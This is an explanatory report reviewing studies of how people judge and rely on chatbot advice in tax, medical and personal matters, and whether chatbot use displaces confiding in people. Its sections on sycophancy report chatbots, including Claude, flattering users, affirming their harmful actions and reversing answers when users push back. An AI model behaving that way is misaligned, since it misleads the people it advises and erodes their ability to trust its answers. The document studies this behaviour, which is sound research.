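relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about tax with a chatbot's help. Each would get 60 right alone, and the chatbot gets 70 right. Each agrees with the chatbot on 60 questions, and their shared answer is right on 45 of those and wrong on 15. On the other 40, the chatbot is right 25 times and the person 15 times.

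| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 15 of 25 (60%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| Keeps a correct answer against wrong advice | 12 of 15 (80%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Times the person follows the chatbot after disagreeing | 18 | 27 |
| **Final score out of 100** | **72** | **67** |

Ben follows the chatbot more often than Anna and accepts more of its good advice, but he scores five points lower because he also accepts most of its bad advice. He would have scored 70 by copying all of the chatbot's answers. Anna scores higher than either she or the chatbot would alone.

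The two rates together also show whether someone can tell good advice from bad. If Ben had followed the chatbot on a random 68% of their disagreements, he would have accepted about 68% of the good advice and resisted about 32% of the bad. So if someone can't tell the difference, their two rates add up to about 100%. Ben's add up to 101% and Anna's to 140%.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier rather than a chatbot. The researchers chose reviews so that the classifier was right half the time. People who saw only its verdict switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 29.6% of the time, and from a correct answer to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. These similar rates are about what one would expect from people who usually stuck to their first answer whatever the advice was. The researchers,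 however, noted that people kept their correct answers 71.9% of the time when the advice was wrong, and took this as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

### What the model's probabilities reveal and its answers don't

A chatbot's text gives users few clues about which answers are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The questions came from trivia quizzes and from multiple-choice exams that most people find very hard.

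The researchers measured a language model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. If you picked one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the model's confidence would be higher for the right one about 75 to 78 times in 100. Participants who read the model's ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only about 59 or 60 times, and guessing would give 50. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that their explanations didn't convey.

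Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers had chosen unusually many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half right. Participants' expectations might have been reasonable for easier questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

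In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. The extra text didn't help them recognise errors. This resembles Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades people largely by writing more.

Participants answered the exam questions after reading the model's answers, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have scored slightly higher by always copying it. Doubting a chatbot only helps people who know something about the subject or can ask someone who does.

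### Ten medical scenarios

The largest of the medical experiments shows that people can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

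| | Chatbots given the full scenario | People using the same chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did about as well at choosing what to do, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the loss happened before the chatbots gave any advice, because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The woman with the ring-shaped rash, for example, might describe the rash but not think to mention the long grass. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario.

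Users then left roughly half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots mentioned about two possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if users had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a clever but unusual check, withholding a symptom on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

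Some errors would have been very hard for a user to detect. Two people sent almost identical descriptions of a bleed on the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that slightly different wording would produce the opposite answer.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with AI-simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients may therefore greatly overestimate how much it helps people.

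### Newer chatbots, mostly without users

Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and current models are much more capable. They might ask for missing details or explain more clearly which possibility is most likely. But the problem may remain, because the models in this experiment could already identify the relevant conditions, and the failures came mainly in conversation.

Much of the medical testing of newer systems uses written cases and no human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. By contrast, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly classified all 28 of the most urgent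 cases in one version of the test. But GPT-5 put only 45.5% of all 112 cases in the right category, little better than GPT-4o's 42.0%.

A chatbot's reliability depends on the kind of emergency, so a user who heard that it "never misses an emergency" or "misses half of them" could be misled by either claim. Few users can find out how its reliability varies, because they often never learn whether an answer was right.

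### Do people believe wrong medical answers?

People often accept wrong medical answers, but the most quoted evidence overstates the problem. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had people rate answers to questions from a telemedicine website without knowing who had written them. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a model that is now very old, and physicians had sorted them into high and low accuracy. Participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of answer.

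However, the physicians who sorted the answers knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been as good as the doctors', in which case participants were right to rate them similarly. The "low-accuracy" category also included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe" instead of wrong.

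Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about common symptoms, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Participants trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less on a 7-point scale, so they could often tell that something was wrong. But 11% to 36% of participants, depending on the exchange, agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate.

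The mistake that fooled the fewest people was telling someone with heartburn to ignore it because heartburn is never dangerous. The one that fooled the most was telling someone with a headache and disturbed vision that the cause was probably eye strain or dehydration. Many people would doubt a claim as sweeping as the first, but the second is an ordinary explanation that is often true, and a reader needs some medical knowledge to see why it might be dangerous. Chatbots make fewer crude mistakes as they improve, so the mistakes that remain may be harder to notice.

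This evidence is fairly weak. Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were accurate without a clinician's check, and showed all participants the exchanges in the same order. Participants also said only what they would do about somebody else's symptoms.

### Why agreement feels like quality

People can also judge an answer to a personal question by comparing it with what they already think. If a chatbot agrees with them, they may conclude that it understands the situation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which people examined an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agreed with its conclusion.

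Agreement can be good evidence, but only from a source that would have disagreed if the person had been wrong. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that she was in the right in a quarrel with her sister. A frank friend would take her side 80% of the time if she was right and 30% of the time if she was wrong. If the friend agrees with her, she should raise her estimate to 80%:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

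A sycophantic chatbot might take her side 90% of the time if she was right and 80% of the time if she was wrong. By the same formula, its agreement should raise her estimate of the chance that she was right to only about 63%. But she sees only that her friend and the chatbot both agreed with her, and the chatbot probably put it better. If she gives its agreement as much weight as her friend's, she will be much too sure that she was right.

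Patients can make a similar mistake with a diagnosis. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients often treated agreement between an AI and their doctor as independent confirmation. The agreement would not be independent confirmation if they had told the AI what the doctor thought, or had not mentioned a symptom to either.

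In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a conflict with an affirming AI became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

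The main objection is that much of the human comparison came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Those strangers risk nothing by being harsh, and a friend would probably be kinder, so the 50% figure may exaggerate how much more flattering a chatbot is than the person someone would otherwise have asked. The objection doesn't affect the experiments on trust, which compared an affirming AI with a less affirming one. People also trusted the more affirming adviser more in Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment.

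### How often Claude flatters

Anthropic measured sycophancy in the roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The company used another Claude model to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

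Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so about 3% of all guidance conversations were both about relationships and sycophantic, which is a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

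Users challenged Claude more often about relationships (21% of conversations) than about other subjects (15% on average). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they didn't. A user who tests a chatbot by arguing with it may therefore get a less reliable answer than its first one. If the chatbot changes its answer to agree with her, she may wrongly think she has corrected a mistake.

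The 9% is hard to compare with Cheng and Lee's result. Anthropic counted conversations that its software classified as excessively agreeable, while Cheng and Lee's team counted how often AI affirmed what people had done, which can be the right response. Anthropic also used one Claude model to grade another, and the grader may have missed the kind of flattery it tends to produce itself. Staff checked only a small number of the grades by hand.

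Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems in which users pushed back or gave a lot of one-sided detail. To test for sycophancy, the company gave the models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new models had to continue as though they had written the flattering replies themselves, which made the test harder. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other subjects.

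But choosing conversations where older models had failed may also have made the improvement look larger. Any model's answers vary, so a new model would probably avoid some of those failures by chance. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things also changed between the models. The results are evidence that companies can reduce sycophancy, but they don't show how often the newer models flatter people in ordinary use.

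### Saying "I am not sure"

If a chatbot's text doesn't show the uncertainty in its probabilities, one remedy is to state that uncertainty in words. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". These phrases strongly affected how much participants trusted the answers. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the truth.

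However, their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They were better at recognising which answers to doubt, but had nothing to replace them with. In ordinary life, someone who reads "I am not sure" could ring a pharmacist, an option the experiment didn't include. The phrase could therefore help more outside the laboratory, if people do seek advice elsewhere.

Denecke and Gabarron found that tentative wording made little difference to how confident the chatbot seemed, perhaps because their tentative answers were much less explicit about uncertainty. Most readers will take "It's probably just eye strain" as reassurance, despite the "probably".

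General disclaimers, such as a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor, showed no consistent benefit either. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% for those without. The answers also differed in other ways, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer. Still, a disclaimer that appears with right and wrong answers alike is unlikely to help much, because people can't use it to tell them apart.

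### Giving reasons

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 paper on AI advice, found that explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but found no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

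Explanations can also lead people to follow wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who got no explanation. Like Ben, they followed the AI more without becoming better at judging its advice.

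Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews had more encouraging results. When the classifier highlighted the words behind its answer, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% without the highlights, and they were not significantly worse at resisting wrong advice. Highlighting may help more than a fluent paragraph because readers can check the words against the review. Even so, people did not do significantly better with the classifier's help than alone.

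### Declining to answer

A chatbot could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the tax chatbot declined 10 of the 15 questions that it got wrong and Ben got right, but also 5 of the 25 that it got right and he got wrong. Ben's score would rise from 67 to about 70, because he would otherwise have accepted most of the bad advice. Anna's score would fall from 72 to about 71, because she could already reject most of the bad advice and would lose some of the good advice. Declining therefore helps most when users can't judge the answers themselves.

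People may also react to an AI giving no advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI's help. For some participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommended answer in the last two decisions.

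Among people who considered themselves financially skilled, 53.3% accepted the AI's later advice if it had sometimes declined to advise them, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. They also found the task less mentally tiring when the AI sometimes declined. Acceptance tended to fall over time among those who always got advice, so declining seems to have kept them from losing interest in the advice more than it increased their trust. Among the other participants, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had sometimes declined (68.1% against 73.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

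This experiment doesn't show that declining helps people avoid errors, because Wolczynski and colleagues chose at random when the AI would decline, and all the advice it gave was sound. A real system would try to decline when it was likely to be wrong, which could help people more. People might also trust its remaining answers too much, which this experiment couldn't test.

### Citations

Links to sources let users check an answer, but the list can look more complete than it is. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 medical questions and compared the studies they cited with those in Cochrane reviews, which are thorough surveys of the medical evidence. On average, a single response cited 39.2% of the studies the expert reviewers had used and only 5.0% of those they had considered and rejected, so the chatbots' choices were far from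 random.

A short answer doesn't need to cite every relevant study, but a selective choice of sources can mislead users. Opening every link helps them catch invented sources. If each source is genuine and supports the answer, though, they may not realize that several omitted studies point the other way.

Many users won't check a chatbot's answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. Reading the evidence may have made people more careful, or careful people may have been more likely to read it. If mainly careful people use citations, the links will be least helpful to the users who need them most.

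### Would a person have given better advice?

These experiments show that people misjudge chatbots, but they don't show whether people judge other people any better. Bean and colleagues compared chatbot users mostly with people who searched the internet or relied on what they knew, not with people who asked a doctor or a friend. Denecke and Gabarron made no comparison with human advice. Shekar and colleagues did include doctors' answers, and participants couldn't tell them from the AI's.

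In a real consultation, a doctor has the important advantage of knowing what to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis, based on the referral letter and the patient's account, matched the one eventually accepted. A doctor who saw the ring-shaped rash would probably ask whether the woman had been walking in long grass.

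A friend may not know to ask. Friends also flatter, as Kelly complained when hers kept taking her side about men. But people often know the weaknesses of the friends and relatives who advise them. A woman may have learned over twenty years that her brother is sensible about money but not about illness, and that her oldest friend has never liked her husband, so she can allow for this in their advice. A chatbot writes equally fluently about money, illness and marriage, which makes it harder to learn where its advice is weak.

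The fairest test would give people the same mixture of right and wrong advice from a chatbot, a doctor and a friend they named, then compare how often they accepted the good advice and rejected the bad. It would also have to account for people who consult more than one source, because one source's mistake can affect another's advice. In the evaluation of ChatGPT Health, some of the written cases included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, these comments significantly changed the tool's recommendations, mostly towards less urgent care. If the woman's husband says her rash is only an insect bite and she repeats this to a chatbot, the chatbot may repeat his mistake and appear to confirm it independently.

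## Does asking a chatbot make people less likely to turn to others?

Talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes people more willing to do it again. In a month-long experiment, it also reduced the share who said they would choose a person. It is much harder to tell whether they then turn to other people less often. In a large English survey, most young people who used a chatbot for mental health support also got help elsewhere, but that doesn't show whether they would have talked to others more without the chatbot.

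### One conversation with an AI or a stranger

Path dependence means that a person's past use of a source influences which source they choose next. Shi and colleagues tested for it in their second and third experiments. After a five-minute conversation with an AI or a human, participants were asked whether they would rather talk to an AI companion or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had just talked to a human. The difference appeared both among people who had originally wanted an AI and among those who had wanted a human.

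Most participants had wanted the AI before they talked to anyone, and the researchers' counts of those first choices do not suggest that AI draws people away from humans, though this result might seem to.

| Partner they talked to | Chose AI before | Chose AI afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Human (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 |

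Talking to a stranger shifted people's preference towards humans about seven times as far as talking to an AI shifted it towards AI. The comparison isn't exact, because the question before the conversation offered "another participant" within minutes, while the one afterwards offered a "human stranger" at some future time. No group answered both questions without a conversation in between. The two kinds of conversation could have had equal effects only if the change in the question had itself shifted answers about 7 points towards the human. That seems unlikely, since a "human stranger" sounds less inviting than a fellow participant.

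People warmed to humans after talking with them, even though they often enjoyed those conversations less than others enjoyed talking with the AI. The likely reason is that each kind of conversation corrected a low opinion of the partner, since the strangers were less judgmental than people had feared and the AI was more supportive than they had expected. Among people who had wanted a human, five minutes with the AI raised their opinion of its emotional support to the level where people who had wanted an AI started.

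In everyday life, though, people have many more chances to revise their opinion of chatbots than of other people. Someone who fears being judged can open a chatbot at any hour without planning to confide in it, but she may go for months without confiding in a person and finding out whether they judge her. Path dependence could therefore favour AI overall, even if a single conversation with a human has a larger effect.

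### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Participants in those experiments answered right after the conversation, and the effect might have worn off by the next day. In their fourth study, run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants ticked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could tick both a chatbot and a human.

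Over the month, the share who ticked the chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who ticked a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had talked about.

| Topics | Ticked a chatbot, start → end | Ticked a human, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

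Daily use alone did not change whom people would confide in. Asking ChatGPT about practical tasks such as spreadsheets for a month apparently does not make someone more inclined to tell it about personal matters such as a divorce.

In the group with personal topics, about 12 more people in every 100 ticked the chatbot and 10 fewer ticked a human. It looks more like people replaced a human with the chatbot than added the chatbot to their list, although the totals don't show whether the same people made both changes. At the end, far more of them still ticked a human than a chatbot.

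People who chose their own topics most resemble ordinary users. Software classed only 9.6% of their conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the group with personal topics, yet their interest in confiding in AI rose almost as much as that group's. Perhaps a few such conversations are enough to raise interest, or they have more influence when the user starts them. The share choosing a human did not fall significantly more in this group than among people who discussed impersonal topics.

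Caution is warranted because the groups differed at the start, when 31.6% of those with personal topics ticked the chatbot, against 20.2% of those with impersonal ones. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Dropouts may explain it, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample. People who disliked discussing their private lives with ChatGPT may have been more likely to quit if assigned to do so, leaving those who were more open to it. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting preferences, but that can't fully correct for who stayed.

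Shi and colleagues also found that the more often ChatGPT validated a participant's feelings during the conversations, the more likely that person was to choose AI at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with about twice the odds of choosing AI. But people who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings and so received more validation. To test whether validation itself makes people more likely to choose AI, researchers have to vary how much the chatbot validates.

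### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Ibrahim and colleagues made a sycophantic and a neutral version of the same model. In their third study, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask about a problem, then discussed the problem with one of the two versions. Afterwards they imagined raising it with the person they had named. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

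In the fourth study, which ran for three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot had a weaker preference for asking close others rather than the AI for personal advice (0.37 points lower on a 7-point scale, d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social lives (d = 0.20), but reported spending about as much time with other people (d = −0.03).

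These effects are small. The shift towards AI appeared early and lasted for all three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether it would grow or level off with longer use.

The lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing people with the chatbot. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by people in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points, mostly because participants felt more understood by the AI. They did not feel significantly less understood by people. A friend who gets distracted or needs to hear the story twice may seem less satisfying after a chatbot that always appears to understand.

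Another possible explanation is that the chatbot had turned users against their friends by siding with the users in quarrels. The researchers tested this with a further 1,099 people and found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more. Twelve conversations might still have that effect, and Cheng and colleagues found that an affirming AI made people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends.

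The three-week study is much better evidence of what flattery adds to a chatbot's effect than of what happens when someone who has never used a chatbot starts asking one for advice. The group without a chatbot completed surveys only at the beginning and end, so it lacks the weekly measurements of satisfaction, time with others and preference for AI. The researchers also had to edit affirming language out of the neutral chatbot's replies because the model tended to flatter. An ordinary chatbot probably falls somewhere between the neutral and flattering versions. Its flattery would also matter less on subjects where the user has done nothing questionable.

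Users may prefer the version that has these effects. In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabeled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Three exchanges with each chatbot might be too few for flattery to become annoying, but in the three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood over time.

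Letting users choose a chatbot's style is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Users who choose the style that makes them feel best have no reason to suspect that it might make time with their friends slightly less satisfying.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they would be asking various sources for personal advice. The researchers concluded that people ended up more comfortable asking the chatbot than any of the human sources. After adjustment for participants' initial ratings, friends scored 0.62 points lower than the chatbot, experts such as therapists 0.66 lower and acquaintances 1.26 lower.

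The adjustment makes these figures easy to misread. They compare, for example, a friend and a chatbot whom someone was equally comfortable asking at the start. People may well have started out more comfortable with their friends, but the paper's text doesn't give the average starting levels. In the researchers' model, each extra point of comfort at the start adds 0.55 points at the end. If friends had started 1 point ahead, the chatbot would have finished barely in front:

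0.62 − (0.55 × 1) = 0.07

If friends had started 1.5 points ahead, they would still have finished about 0.2 points ahead. The chatbot would have gained on friends in both cases but overtaken them only in the first.

The question about chatbots also changed. At the start it was about "an AI chatbot", with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, but at the end it was about the chatbot participants had used all week. The question about friends stayed the same. So participants may have become comfortable with that chatbot without feeling differently about chatbots in general.

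More worryingly, participants in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking people for advice. But every group used an AI, so the study can't show whether the same change would have happened after a week without one. The topics could have caused the change. On the third day, participants discussed someone who drained their energy, on the fourth a time when someone had hurt them, and on the fifth a difficult conversation they needed to have. Writing about these topics in a diary for a week might also put someone off asking a friend for advice.

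The third group discussed the same topics without becoming less comfortable asking friends or experts, so the topics are probably not the whole explanation. Its chatbot had a summary of each participant's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality. In the other two groups, the chatbot either remembered earlier conversations or started afresh every day. After seeing the results, Akbulut and colleagues guessed that advice based on a questionnaire felt more machine-like, and so less like a substitute for a person's advice. The questionnaire group was 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the group whose chatbot started afresh, a statistically significant difference. It was also 0.25 points more comfortable asking friends, but that difference was only borderline significant.

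### People who ask everyone

Young Americans who ask chatbots about their mental health seem more likely than others to seek professional help too. In a survey reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain and colleagues, 2026), those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot about it, after adjustment for other characteristics.

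In the largest survey, 24,132 school and college students in England answered questions in spring 2025 about where they had got mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). Only 2.7%, or 662 students, had used a general-purpose chatbot for this in the past year. Of these, 92.1% had also had help elsewhere, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care services. That leaves about 52 students who had relied on a chatbot alone, roughly one in 460 of the whole sample.

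The survey's report, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, concludes that chatbots supplement other support rather than replace it. This fairly describes which sources students used, but it doesn't show how much they used each one. A boy who talked to his mother once and to ChatGPT every night would count among the 92.1%. The survey also doesn't show whether he would have talked to her more often without ChatGPT.

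People with more troubles tend to seek more help of every kind. This can make chatbot users look more sociable even if chatbots reduce how often they talk to friends. In an invented example, a school has 100 troubled students and 100 untroubled ones, and using a chatbot lowers the chance of talking to a friend by 10 percentage points in both groups.

| | Chatbot users who talk to a friend | Non-users who talk to a friend |
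|---|---|---|
| Troubled students | 28 of 40 (70%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Untroubled students | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| **All students** | **29 of 50 (58%)** | **66 of 150 (44%)** |

A survey of the whole school would find that chatbot users talk to friends more, because most of the users are troubled. The surveys therefore can't rule out that chatbots replace some conversations, but they are evidence against the idea that most young people who confide in a chatbot no longer turn to anyone else. In the English survey, 63.2% of those who had used a chatbot for support still wanted more help.

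Surveys that suggest the opposite have a similar weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, partly through less interaction with people. But someone whose closest friend has moved away might have less company, feel worse and spend more time on the app, even if the app does no harm.

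### What a chatbot takes the place of

People who choose a chatbot over a person could miss a chance to become less lonely. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 296 first-semester students. Only those who texted a random fellow student for two weeks became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology. The chatbot helped with loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day.

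Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot. That relief may make it hard for users to notice that the conversations aren't helping in the longer run. Folk compared chatbots to "social junk food" and thought people might be talking to AI instead of a person, who would have been more rewarding to talk to. Folk also described a two-way link between chatbot use and loneliness, but cautioned against calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives could explain both.

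A student who talks to a chatbot instead of texting a classmate misses something that might have helped. If she would otherwise have spent the evening alone, the trial gives no reason to think she will end up lonelier. The trial assigned students to one activity or another, so it can't show how often people use a chatbot in place of a classmate when they are free to talk to both. New students may also benefit more than most people from talking to a fellow student, because they are looking for friends.

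### Giving up AI for two weeks

The closest evidence on what people do comes from an experiment in which they stopped using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Most were not using AI for company, and 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity.

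People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who gave it up for a day (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). In written answers, participants said they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, and paid more attention to their social lives.

This is compatible with the month-long ChatGPT experiment, in which impersonal conversations didn't change whom people would confide in, because people can keep the same preferences and still have fewer occasions to talk. A woman who can't ask ChatGPT why her spreadsheet is broken asks a colleague, who fixes it and asks about her weekend. If she had asked ChatGPT, she would have missed that conversation, even if she would never tell ChatGPT about her weekend.

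The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI, and people who give something up for two weeks may look for benefits. The evidence that they turned to others comes from their own descriptions, which don't show how many extra requests they made. Giving up a tool after organising work around it may also affect people differently from never having used it.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after participants had gone back to using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02), which is also puzzling. If using AI makes people lonely, the benefit should have started to disappear. Perhaps participants had got back into the habit of asking colleagues and kept it up, which would also be path dependence, but towards asking people instead of AI.

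### Seeing the same people, telling them less

Ibrahim and colleagues found no fall in time spent with others. With roughly 340 people in each group, their study could have missed a small fall but probably not a large one. However, the time people spend together doesn't show what they talk about. Suppose a woman discusses a quarrel at work with a chatbot and feels she has talked about it enough. She has dinner with her sister as usual and doesn't mention it. Her social time is unchanged, but her sister can't offer an opinion or ask later how the quarrel turned out.

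A chatbot can also lead someone to turn to other people more. Coco, the teacher whom Wan and Hwang interviewed, told her parents more about her life after an AI suggested that what seemed like blame from them was really worry. If some people confide less in their families and others confide more, an average could hide both changes.

Most of the measured shifts are in what people say they would do, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these may not carry over into behaviour. People may use chatbots less than they say, or more. Someone who chooses a chatbot on a survey may still ring her brother when something goes badly wrong. But in Yu and colleagues' experiment with short tasks, people used AI more than a separate group said they would, because a tool that is already open is easy to use.

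The experiments also cover a month at most, while many people have used chatbots for years. Extending the trend over a longer period would be a mistake. Among people assigned personal topics, the share choosing a chatbot rose by 11.6 points in a month, and at that rate everyone in the group would choose one within about five more months. The effects of a single conversation can fade, as they did when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people an AI had persuaded, but regular users keep having new conversations that could renew them.

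Shi and colleagues propose that when a conversation becomes emotional, the chatbot should encourage the user to contact a person as well. This would be easy to try, though users who came to the chatbot to avoid being judged by people might not welcome the suggestion.

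## How do these preferences shape the use of AI at school, at work and in customer service?

Students turn to AI early because it is quick, although they trust teachers and tutors more. Office workers say they would ask colleagues somewhat less after using AI for a task, and those who use it openly risk looking lazy. Customers often avoid a company's chatbot even when starting with it would save them time, because it may fail and pass them on to someone else.

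### Which sources students use and trust

Most research on students covers those in computing, who probably took up AI sooner than others. *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (Hou, Mettille and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 47 computing students in North America between July and October 2023. At least once a day, 70% searched online for help, 32% asked friends and 23% asked ChatGPT. A third never used ChatGPT. The students ranked ChatGPT and the internet as the fastest sources, but thought help from instructors and teaching assistants was better and more trustworthy.

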